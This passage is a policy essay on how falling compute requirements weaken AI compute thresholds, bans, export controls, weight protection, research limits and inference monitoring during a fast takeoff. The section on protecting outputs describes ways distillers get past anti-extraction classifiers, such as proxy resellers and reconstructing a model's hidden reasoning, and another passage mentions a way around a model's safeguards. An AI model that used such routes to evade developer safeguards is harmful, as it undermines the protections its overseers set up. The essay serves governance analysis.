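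The amendment also changed which companies have the heaviest duties. According to Cooley, the original law applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a large developer is now defined by revenue. The revenue threshold is $500 million a year, including affiliated companies, as in California. A well-funded start-up can pay $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP long before it earns that much. As the compute needed for a capability falls, more of the developers who can reach it will be such start-ups, so a lower FLOP threshold would not by itself bring them under the heaviest duties.

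Only the legislatures can change the 10^26 figure. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but its recommendations don't change the law. A state can act quickly once the main parties agree. In New York, the governor had already negotiated the RAISE Act amendment with lawmakers when they introduced it on 6 January 2026, and signed it 80 days later, on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law as a whole took much longer. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

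### Legal delays at takeoff speed

The compute needed for the dangerous capability keeps falling while officials wait. The table shows how far it falls for four lengths of delay, at the middle rate of 10x a year.

| Delay | Ordinary pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification, 2 weeks | 1.1x | 1.2x | 2.4x |
| New York's 2026 amendment, 80 days | 1.7x | 2.7x | 155x |
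| EU objection period, 3 months | 1.8x | 3.2x | 316x |
| EU objection period if extended, 6 months | 3.2x | 10x | 100,000x |

At the ordinary pace, all these delays are tolerable. At twice that pace, which is close to what METR measured at Anthropic, compute requirements would fall tenfold during an extended objection period, so the Commission would have to set its new threshold ten times lower to allow for the delay. At ten times the ordinary pace, a threshold that was right when adopted would be about 300 times too high three months later. The last entry, a 100,000-fold decline, extrapolates a pace that would probably not last, but a threshold would fail long before requirements fell that far.

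Legislators could avoid the wait by writing a schedule of threshold reductions into the law. Neither the EU nor the two states have done so.

Reporting deadlines hold up better because they don't require anyone to agree on a new number. At ten times the ordinary pace, two weeks would bring about five months of ordinary progress, so a report that arrived after two weeks would be late but still useful. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries matter in a takeoff because the most capable models may remain unreleased, but the state would need them more often than every three months.

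### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, has much lower limits. It would limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Existing models could stay in use. The agreement is meant to prevent the development of AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. It would also restrict research that could defeat the limits.

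At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 and one of 10^22 about $7,000. The ban would therefore affect small companies and universities, which the EU and state thresholds mostly don't affect. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low.

Even so, Scher and colleagues estimate that two 2025 models took only four to five times the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP to train: about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If requirements fall 10x a year, a developer can match R1 within the limit about seven months after its release, and gpt-oss-120b after about eight. R1 came out in January 2025, so by this estimate a run within the limit could already have matched it when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues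 also estimate that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outperformed the older Qwen2.5-72B, took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with 8.6 × 10^24 for the older model.

So the ban would not hold capability at the level of late 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that by the time an agreement takes effect, models trained at the limit will be more capable than today's models trained with the same compute, potentially much more. At the middle rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP after a year of negotiation would produce a model as capable as a run of 10^25 FLOP would have at the start. Governments would need to lower the limit during the negotiations to keep its original effect.

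The agreement also requires approval for training runs from 10^22 FLOP, which covers runs too small for its ban. Inspectors can ask what data a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP uses, and they might notice that the model is learning from a stronger one. No existing law gives officials a comparable power over runs of that size. In the worked example, at the middle rate, the compute requirement falls below the ban's threshold after three years but stays above the approval threshold until year five. The approval rule is hard to enforce because a permitted cluster of 16 H100s can pass 10^22 FLOP in less than three weeks without anyone monitoring it.

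Changing the limits could be quicker than in the EU, because Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the number of governments needed for a change small. The US and China would be the first members of an executive council. They could agree on a new limit in a day if they wanted the same thing, but they may not, because a lower limit could hurt one country's companies more than the other's, and each side might suspect the other of exploiting the change.

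A ban that takes effect early and holds could also prevent the takeoff, because nobody would train the 10^27 model and AI systems capable of speeding up research tenfold might not appear. If the ban takes effect after a takeoff has begun, the three years shrink to less than four months. The ban's chance of success therefore depends more on when governments sign it than on the exact compute threshold.

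### Export controls as a test of the chokepoint

US export controls on AI chips test the assumption behind all these rules, that limiting access to chips limits what a developer can do. Since October 2022, the US has barred sales to China of chips above set performance levels. The Commerce Department can tighten these controls without a vote in Congress.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, looked like a serious failure for this policy. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, for 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market, slowing the links between chips to comply with the 2022 US rules. The US extended the rules to cover the H800 in October 2023, but this didn't affect the H800s already in China. Training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24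 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

The $5.6 million figure covers renting the chips for the final run and, as DeepSeek's report states, leaves out earlier research and experiments. Buying a cluster of that size, about 2,000 chips, would cost around $64 million at the price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. Still, such a cluster is small by the standards of a large company, and controls that leave hundreds of thousands of chips in a country can't prevent a run of this size.

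Reports from November 2026, however, link delays in Chinese model releases to tighter US rules on rented chips, which Chinese companies had used to train models abroad. We would expect such delays if chips were still scarce enough to matter. But they are weaker evidence than a measured loss of capability, because a company with enough chips to train a model may still postpone its release if it lacks the chips to serve users. Developers also have other reasons to delay a model and may prefer to blame the US rules.

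Both cases fit the view that the chokepoint gives governments limited control. Controls can slow a country's developers by reducing the number of experiments and large runs they can do and the number of users they can serve. But controls can't keep a particular capability from a developer who already has a few thousand chips and can wait for better methods or learn from a stronger model. A delay of several months can therefore be a success for a government that wants to preserve its lead over a rival, but it only postpones the problem for one trying to deny everyone a dangerous capability.

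That time matters more in a takeoff, because a developer short of chips falls behind quickly even if it knows the new methods. But rules written during a takeoff would come too late to affect chips already installed.

### What Hooker's objection defeats

Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Scaling laws predict a model's error on text far better than they predict specific abilities. Better data, further training and more compute at inference can all make a model more capable while adding little to its training compute. Small models also keep overtaking larger, older ones. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year with only 8 billion.

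The gap between the two models is smaller in FLOP than in parameters. Llama 3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon but was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. The rule of thumb gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, about a fivefold difference. The example still supports her point that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated, because the models were released only seven months apart.

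Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold, which they say is to give regulators visibility into the models most likely to be dangerous and to make developers invest in understanding the risks. A threshold has to identify those models early and cheaply, and the alternatives do this badly. Capability tests measure risk better but require a trained model. The number of users is unknown before release. Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods, would follow capability more closely, but regulators would first have to agree on how much the methods had improved, and published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

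They are right that nobody has offered a better first filter, but their advice on what to count now looks weaker. They recommended leaving out post-training compute because it was usually about 1% of pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5x to 20x increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could thus perform like one trained with 10^26, even if post-training adds only a few percent to its compute. The EU's broader count includes those few percent but misses most of the gain, which supports Hooker's position on this point.

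Her objection is decisive against a ban that rests on a single permanent number, and against any rule that treats a model below the threshold as safe. It applies only partly to the draft agreement, because the agreement's limits can change and it requires approval for smaller runs. But the agreement still fails if its limits fall more slowly than the compute requirement.

The objection is much weaker against a filter for the largest runs. The companies most likely to develop a new dangerous capability first will probably keep using nearly all the compute they can get, even as their methods improve. Their runs should therefore stay above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP during a takeoff, and regulators should still receive a notice. A faster decline in compute requirements mainly makes the filter worse at finding developers who reach the same capability later. For the first dangerous model, a notice helps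 only if the regulator can test the model and act on the result before the capability spreads.

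## Choosing a response as a threshold weakens

At today's pace of research, several responses can delay the spread of the dangerous capability in the worked example by another year or two. If research runs ten times faster, the same responses delay it by only weeks, and most of them take longer than that to adopt. A government that takes a fast takeoff seriously therefore has to prepare its response beforehand.

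| Response | Time to put in place | Time bought at the ordinary pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending access to a model | hours | as long as the order lasts | as long as the order lasts |
| Preventing all copying (3x a year, d = 5) | weeks to months | up to 18 months | up to 8 weeks |
| Cutting the threshold tenfold (3x a year) | 3 to 6 months in the EU | 2.1 years | 11 weeks |
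| Cutting the threshold tenfold (10x a year) | 3 to 6 months in the EU | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Research limits that halve the pace (10x a year, threshold of 10^25) | probably years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| Monitoring every machine larger than a gaming card | probably years | 1 to 3 years | 5 to 16 weeks |

### Suspending access

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can take a model away from its users within hours. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government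 lifted the controls on 30 June (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and access returned the next day.

The order held for 18 days. At the worked example's rate of 10x a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of only 1.1 in that time, or about 3 if progress is ten times faster. A column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, says that for such an order to work, Washington has to assume that the companies comply, the technology doesn't leak, and nobody copies it. The last assumption is doubtful. By the earlier estimate, a distiller could collect in less than a day the 4 billion tokens that were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and both models had already been public for longer than that when the order was issued. An order issued before release would avoid this problem.

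The order also applied to only one company. On 13 June the Chinese developer Zhipu announced GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than GLM 5.2 on average, and that a Western model comparable to GLM 5.2 came out about four months earlier. The order therefore withheld only roughly the last few months of progress from foreign users.

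The order was highly disruptive for such a short gain. Anthropic said it recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow way around its safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any bypass. The company has an obvious interest in this account. It also said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent legal process. Such a process would have to state in advance what evidence justifies an order, because an afternoon is too little time to negotiate it.

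### Protecting the weights and the outputs

One simple way to protect a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold them, so that the developer has time to notice the copying. At 10 megabits per second, the 2,000 GB model in the worked example takes 18 days to copy instead of four and a half hours, and a 4-bit version takes five days.

The same connection can carry the text of about 6,000 conversations. A model with a million simultaneous users needs about 160 times as much capacity, and a thief could hide the weights in that traffic. The limit is therefore most practical for a model that only the developer's staff use. It also slows researchers who need to move large files. Barnett adds that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves earlier versions, so there are many copies to guard. One theft is enough to lose control of the weights,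 and nobody has found a way to verify that all copies of a model are gone.

Limiting what the model's answers reveal makes distillation harder. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning because of new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, runs a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and bans, caps or bills the accounts that persist. Anthropic says the classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning, and ChinaTalk reports that its testers' success rate at recovering it fell from 54% to under 1%.

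If these limits slowed every distiller by the same factor, collecting 4 billion tokens of reasoning would take nine days to three months instead of one day. Collecting 400 billion would take at least two and a half years instead of three months. Output limits therefore hinder copying broad ability much more than copying one narrow skill.

But Anthropic's figure counts tokens, and a rival that loses 99% of the tokens may lose much less than 99% of the benefit. Interconnects calls quantity a crude measure of what distillation contributes, because a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student model worse. Rivals can also get around the limits. ChinaTalk describes resellers who offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, some of whom sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. It also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a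 question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways past its safeguards.

Anthropic lost significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of the safeguards, according to The Tribune. The safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, points out that developers authorise some distillation, for example to make smaller models or adapt them to the life sciences.

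Even perfect protection against copying delays outsiders only for a limited time, because they eventually no longer need a teacher model. With g = 3 and d = 5, the delay is at most the 18 months that copying would save, or less than eight weeks at ten times the pace. Actual protection has probably delayed them less. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November 2026 that the Chinese lag could grow from 3–6 months to as much as 9 months. That estimate includes the effect of tighter rules on renting chips, so output limits can account for only part of the increase.

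### Delaying release

A company can also keep a new model to itself for longer. ChinaTalk analyses what would happen if US companies held back every new model for an extra six months of testing. Their true lead would probably hold and might widen, despite the common worry that China would catch up, because they would keep improving their models internally. If following closely behind the US is worth about six months of progress, Chinese companies would also lose about six months of new US models to learn from.

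A delay postpones the first copy below a compute threshold by less than the length of the delay. In the worked example, with g = 3 and d = 5, a student could have the capability with less than 10^26 FLOP after 7.6 months. A six-month delay ends before then, so it prevents earlier copies but doesn't postpone the first one below the threshold. A one-year delay postpones it by about four months. At ten times the pace, the first such copy would be possible after about three weeks, and a delay of 11 weeks or more would postpone it by eight weeks, the most that protection from copying can achieve.

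Delaying a release makes the public wait for the benefits and the company wait for its revenue. In a takeoff, a more serious drawback is that a delay doesn't slow the company's own research, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. The company could use the unreleased model to build the next one while outsiders know less and less about what it has. It should therefore have to report to the government on its internal models during a delay. A delay fails if someone steals the weights or a competitor with a similar model refuses to wait.

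### Giving defenders a head start

The measures described so far only delay others from getting the capability. Defenders can use that time if they get the model first. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public over fears of misuse but made available to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports Anthropic's claim that the model found severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes how partners could find and repair such flaws before attackers exploited them. When Anthropic later released Fable 5 to the public, it routed requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model.

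The head start may last six to ten months at today's pace. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* forecasts that China will match the most powerful US models about six months later. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of Zhipu promised a Chinese model that matches Mythos before the end of 2026, while the think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027, about ten months after Washington began to deal with Mythos in April 2026. If the pace increased tenfold and the lag shrank in proportion, six months would become 18 days.

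AI can speed up finding flaws and writing repairs, but hospitals and power companies still have to install the repairs, and eighteen days is very little time for that. Attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw, so organisations that update slowly can end up worse off. Someone also has to choose who gets access to the model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had been discussing Mythos Preview with a handful of organisations in India but had not yet shared it with them. Giving more organisations access protects more systems but also adds places from which the model could leak.

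For some dangers, there is little for defenders to repair. Scher and colleagues argue that attack will be cheap and defence infeasibly difficult for at least some technologies, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Early access is therefore a good response to a cyber capability but a much weaker one to a biological capability, where the time is better spent controlling materials and preparing medical countermeasures.

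### Changing the trigger

Cutting a compute threshold tenfold extends its usefulness by the time it takes the compute requirement to fall tenfold. If the requirement falls 3x a year, that takes 2.1 years. If it normally falls 10x a year but progress becomes ten times faster, that takes five weeks, which is less than the three months that the European Parliament and Council have to object to a new EU threshold.

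Lowering the threshold also brings many more harmless models under the rule. A cut from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would add Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, which people have been able to download for more than a year. It would also affect universities and small companies. A filter would make them do some unnecessary testing, and a ban would stop them from training such models.

A law could instead index the threshold, so that it falls automatically:

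threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ m^t

m is the yearly decline that the regulator expects or has measured. If m equals the true rate g, a threshold that covers the capability at the start covers it indefinitely. If the regulator assumes 3x and the true rate is 10x, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP stops covering the capability after 1.9 years instead of one. At ten times the ordinary pace, the same schedule extends coverage by about two days.

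The regulator would therefore have to measure the rate repeatedly. It could choose a test score and track the least compute that any new model needs to reach it. During a takeoff, however, the largest gains may come from methods that the leading company has not published. The regulator could require large developers to report how much compute they would now need to match one of their older models, and audit their reports. Developers would have a reason to understate their progress, because they benefit from a higher threshold.

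An indexed threshold eventually covers people whom nobody intended to regulate. If it falls 10x a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP reaches 10^22 in four years, and a run of that size costs about $7,000 at today's price. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of the clusters that need monitoring has to fall as well. A limit of 16 H100s would shrink to a single chip in 2.5 years at 3x a year, or in 14 months at 10x. The limit would then reach consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and consider it morally undesirable to try.

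Capability tests avoid this problem, because a dangerous model fails the test however little compute went into it. But they work only on a finished model that the regulator knows about. This makes them well suited to deciding whether a company may release a model, but they can't enforce a ban on training it. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities, and that research on how AI could cause a catastrophe is at an early stage, so it is hard to say which score indicates danger.

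Duties based on a developer's size weaken less as compute requirements fall, because a company with hundreds of thousands of chips remains large even if its next model takes a thousand times less compute. Total compute or research spending would measure size better than the revenue test in California and New York, since a well-funded start-up can fall below the revenue threshold. Duties based on size would probably cover the first developer of the dangerous capability throughout a takeoff. They wouldn't cover the small developers who reproduce it, so a government that wants to stop those developers has to slow the fall in compute requirements.

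### Restricting research

The responses above don't change how fast compute requirements fall. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would try to slow the decline by prohibiting research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, would stay legal. In the permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only approved methods, for instance from a published list. Inspectors would treat a new method in such a run as evidence of prohibited research.

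Scher and colleagues give three reasons for going this far. Steady progress would gradually make the permitted clusters dangerous. A single discovery can also reduce compute requirements suddenly. They cite a 7.2-fold saving from the Transformer, equivalent to almost two years of progress at 3x a year. And some approach other than today's neural networks might need far less compute. A sudden jump is the hardest to handle with a threshold because it comes with little warning.

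In the worked example, compute requirements fall 10x a year and reach 10^25 FLOP in two years. Research restrictions that halved the pace would extend this to four years, and restrictions that cut it to 1.5x a year would extend it to 11. No other response in this section offers a comparable gain, which explains why Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

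A softer alternative is to cap the compute that researchers can use and let them study what they like. In an earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett tested how well this would have worked. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or the models they were based on. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware used, then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s.

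Losing half of the innovations would have halved the pace if they had all saved the same amount of compute. But the Transformer, which probably saved more than most of the others, would have stayed well under both caps. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Another nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

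The study could understate or overstate how much a cap would slow research. It counts only the experiments in the published papers, so it leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, which a cap might have blocked. But researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully, and might have concentrated on methods that help small runs, which a threshold doesn't cover. The study also excludes closed models and post-training. Among innovations that needed a measurable amount of compute, total compute rose 2.5x a year. If that continues, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap might slow research more than it would have in the past.

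The most obvious objection to research restrictions is that they limit scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary, pointing to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. The comparison is imperfect because a method that reduces the compute needed for training helps a hospital's model as much as a dangerous one, which makes it harder to prohibit only the harmful research. Tracking and interviewing researchers also creates powers that a government could abuse. The draft's reply is that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more, but this will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

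Verification is also difficult, because an algorithm can fit on a page and a small team can develop it without a building that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which they expect to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If well-known researchers disappeared into a secret programme, others might notice. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not open their classified programmes to inspectors.

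AI systems that do research undermine research restrictions. Inspectors can interview 10,000 people, but the chips that trained the model in the worked example could run about a million copies of it. Once such a model exists, restricting research requires controlling what chips compute. It is therefore much easier to prevent a takeoff with research restrictions than to slow one already under way.

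### Monitoring inference

While only one developer has a dangerous model, a government can monitor its use at a small number of known sites. Barnett recommends starting this as soon as such a model exists, along with surveillance to detect theft. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons development or AI research, or check that the chips run only approved models.

The task becomes much larger once the weights are public or stolen. A single server with eight chips can run the model in the worked example, so the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would already be too high. The government would have to find every such server, including those bought years ago. If the model has a mixture-of-experts design, a server without AI chips may be enough to run it.

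Even if a government managed all this, it would gain time only until a smaller model with the same capability fits on a gaming card, after which it would have to inspect people's homes. Shrinking the model that far takes one to three years at the ordinary pace and five to 16 weeks at ten times that pace.

The technology for telling training from inference is not ready either. Barnett says it needs to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. If rival states don't trust the monitoring, their last resort is to switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors check, which would also end all the harmless uses. Governments could help in advance, with less disruption, by requiring new chips to report their location and encouraging small customers to rent computing power in the cloud instead of buying chips. Both steps would limit the number of places that need monitoring, but neither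 affects chips already in private hands.

### Acting before a clear signal

Barnett advises governments not to wait for proof of danger. Nobody knows how widely chips can spread before control becomes impossible, or, until a model is trained, what it will be able to do, so a government may learn only afterwards that it has passed a point of no return. He also considers better algorithms and dangerous models almost impossible to take back, whereas a government can recover from, say, a failure in its monitoring equipment. For now, he wants fairly modest measures: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring methods, requiring reports from developers and talking to China.

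The case against early action is stronger for burdensome controls, especially if one country adopts them alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances, so it would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. But in the model, some domestic rules that make the leader's development safer raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when systems are very capable and a racing follower can catch up.

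Timing is also a problem for a joint pause. In Gan's model, both countries' stock of compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner and leave the other less time to respond. In his main example, both countries are better off cooperating for only 18.9 months. If so, a pause that begins two years before the danger could end before the danger arrives. The figures are illustrative, and Gan says they are not estimates of real capabilities or risks. They also depend heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving it extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start.

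Waiting to slow down until one country is far enough ahead is also a weak plan. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the US would need before slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that the need to get ahead first will become a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

Barnett and Gan disagree less than they seem to, because having cheap monitoring that already works makes a later pause possible and lets it last longer. Even someone who thinks a pause today would be a mistake has strong reasons to build that monitoring now. There are also strong reasons to prepare secure weights, reports on internal models and a list of defenders who should get early access, all of which are useful even if no takeoff comes.

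Bans and research restrictions are different, because a false alarm would disrupt a lot of work and progress at today's pace leaves some time to decide. But at ten times that pace, a legislature starting from nothing will act too late. It could instead pass the law in advance and let a regulator activate it when specified evidence appears, such as an audit finding that a company's research has sped up fivefold. The controls could then take effect within days. If the powers expired after a few months unless the legislature renewed them, a false alarm would mean only months of lost work.
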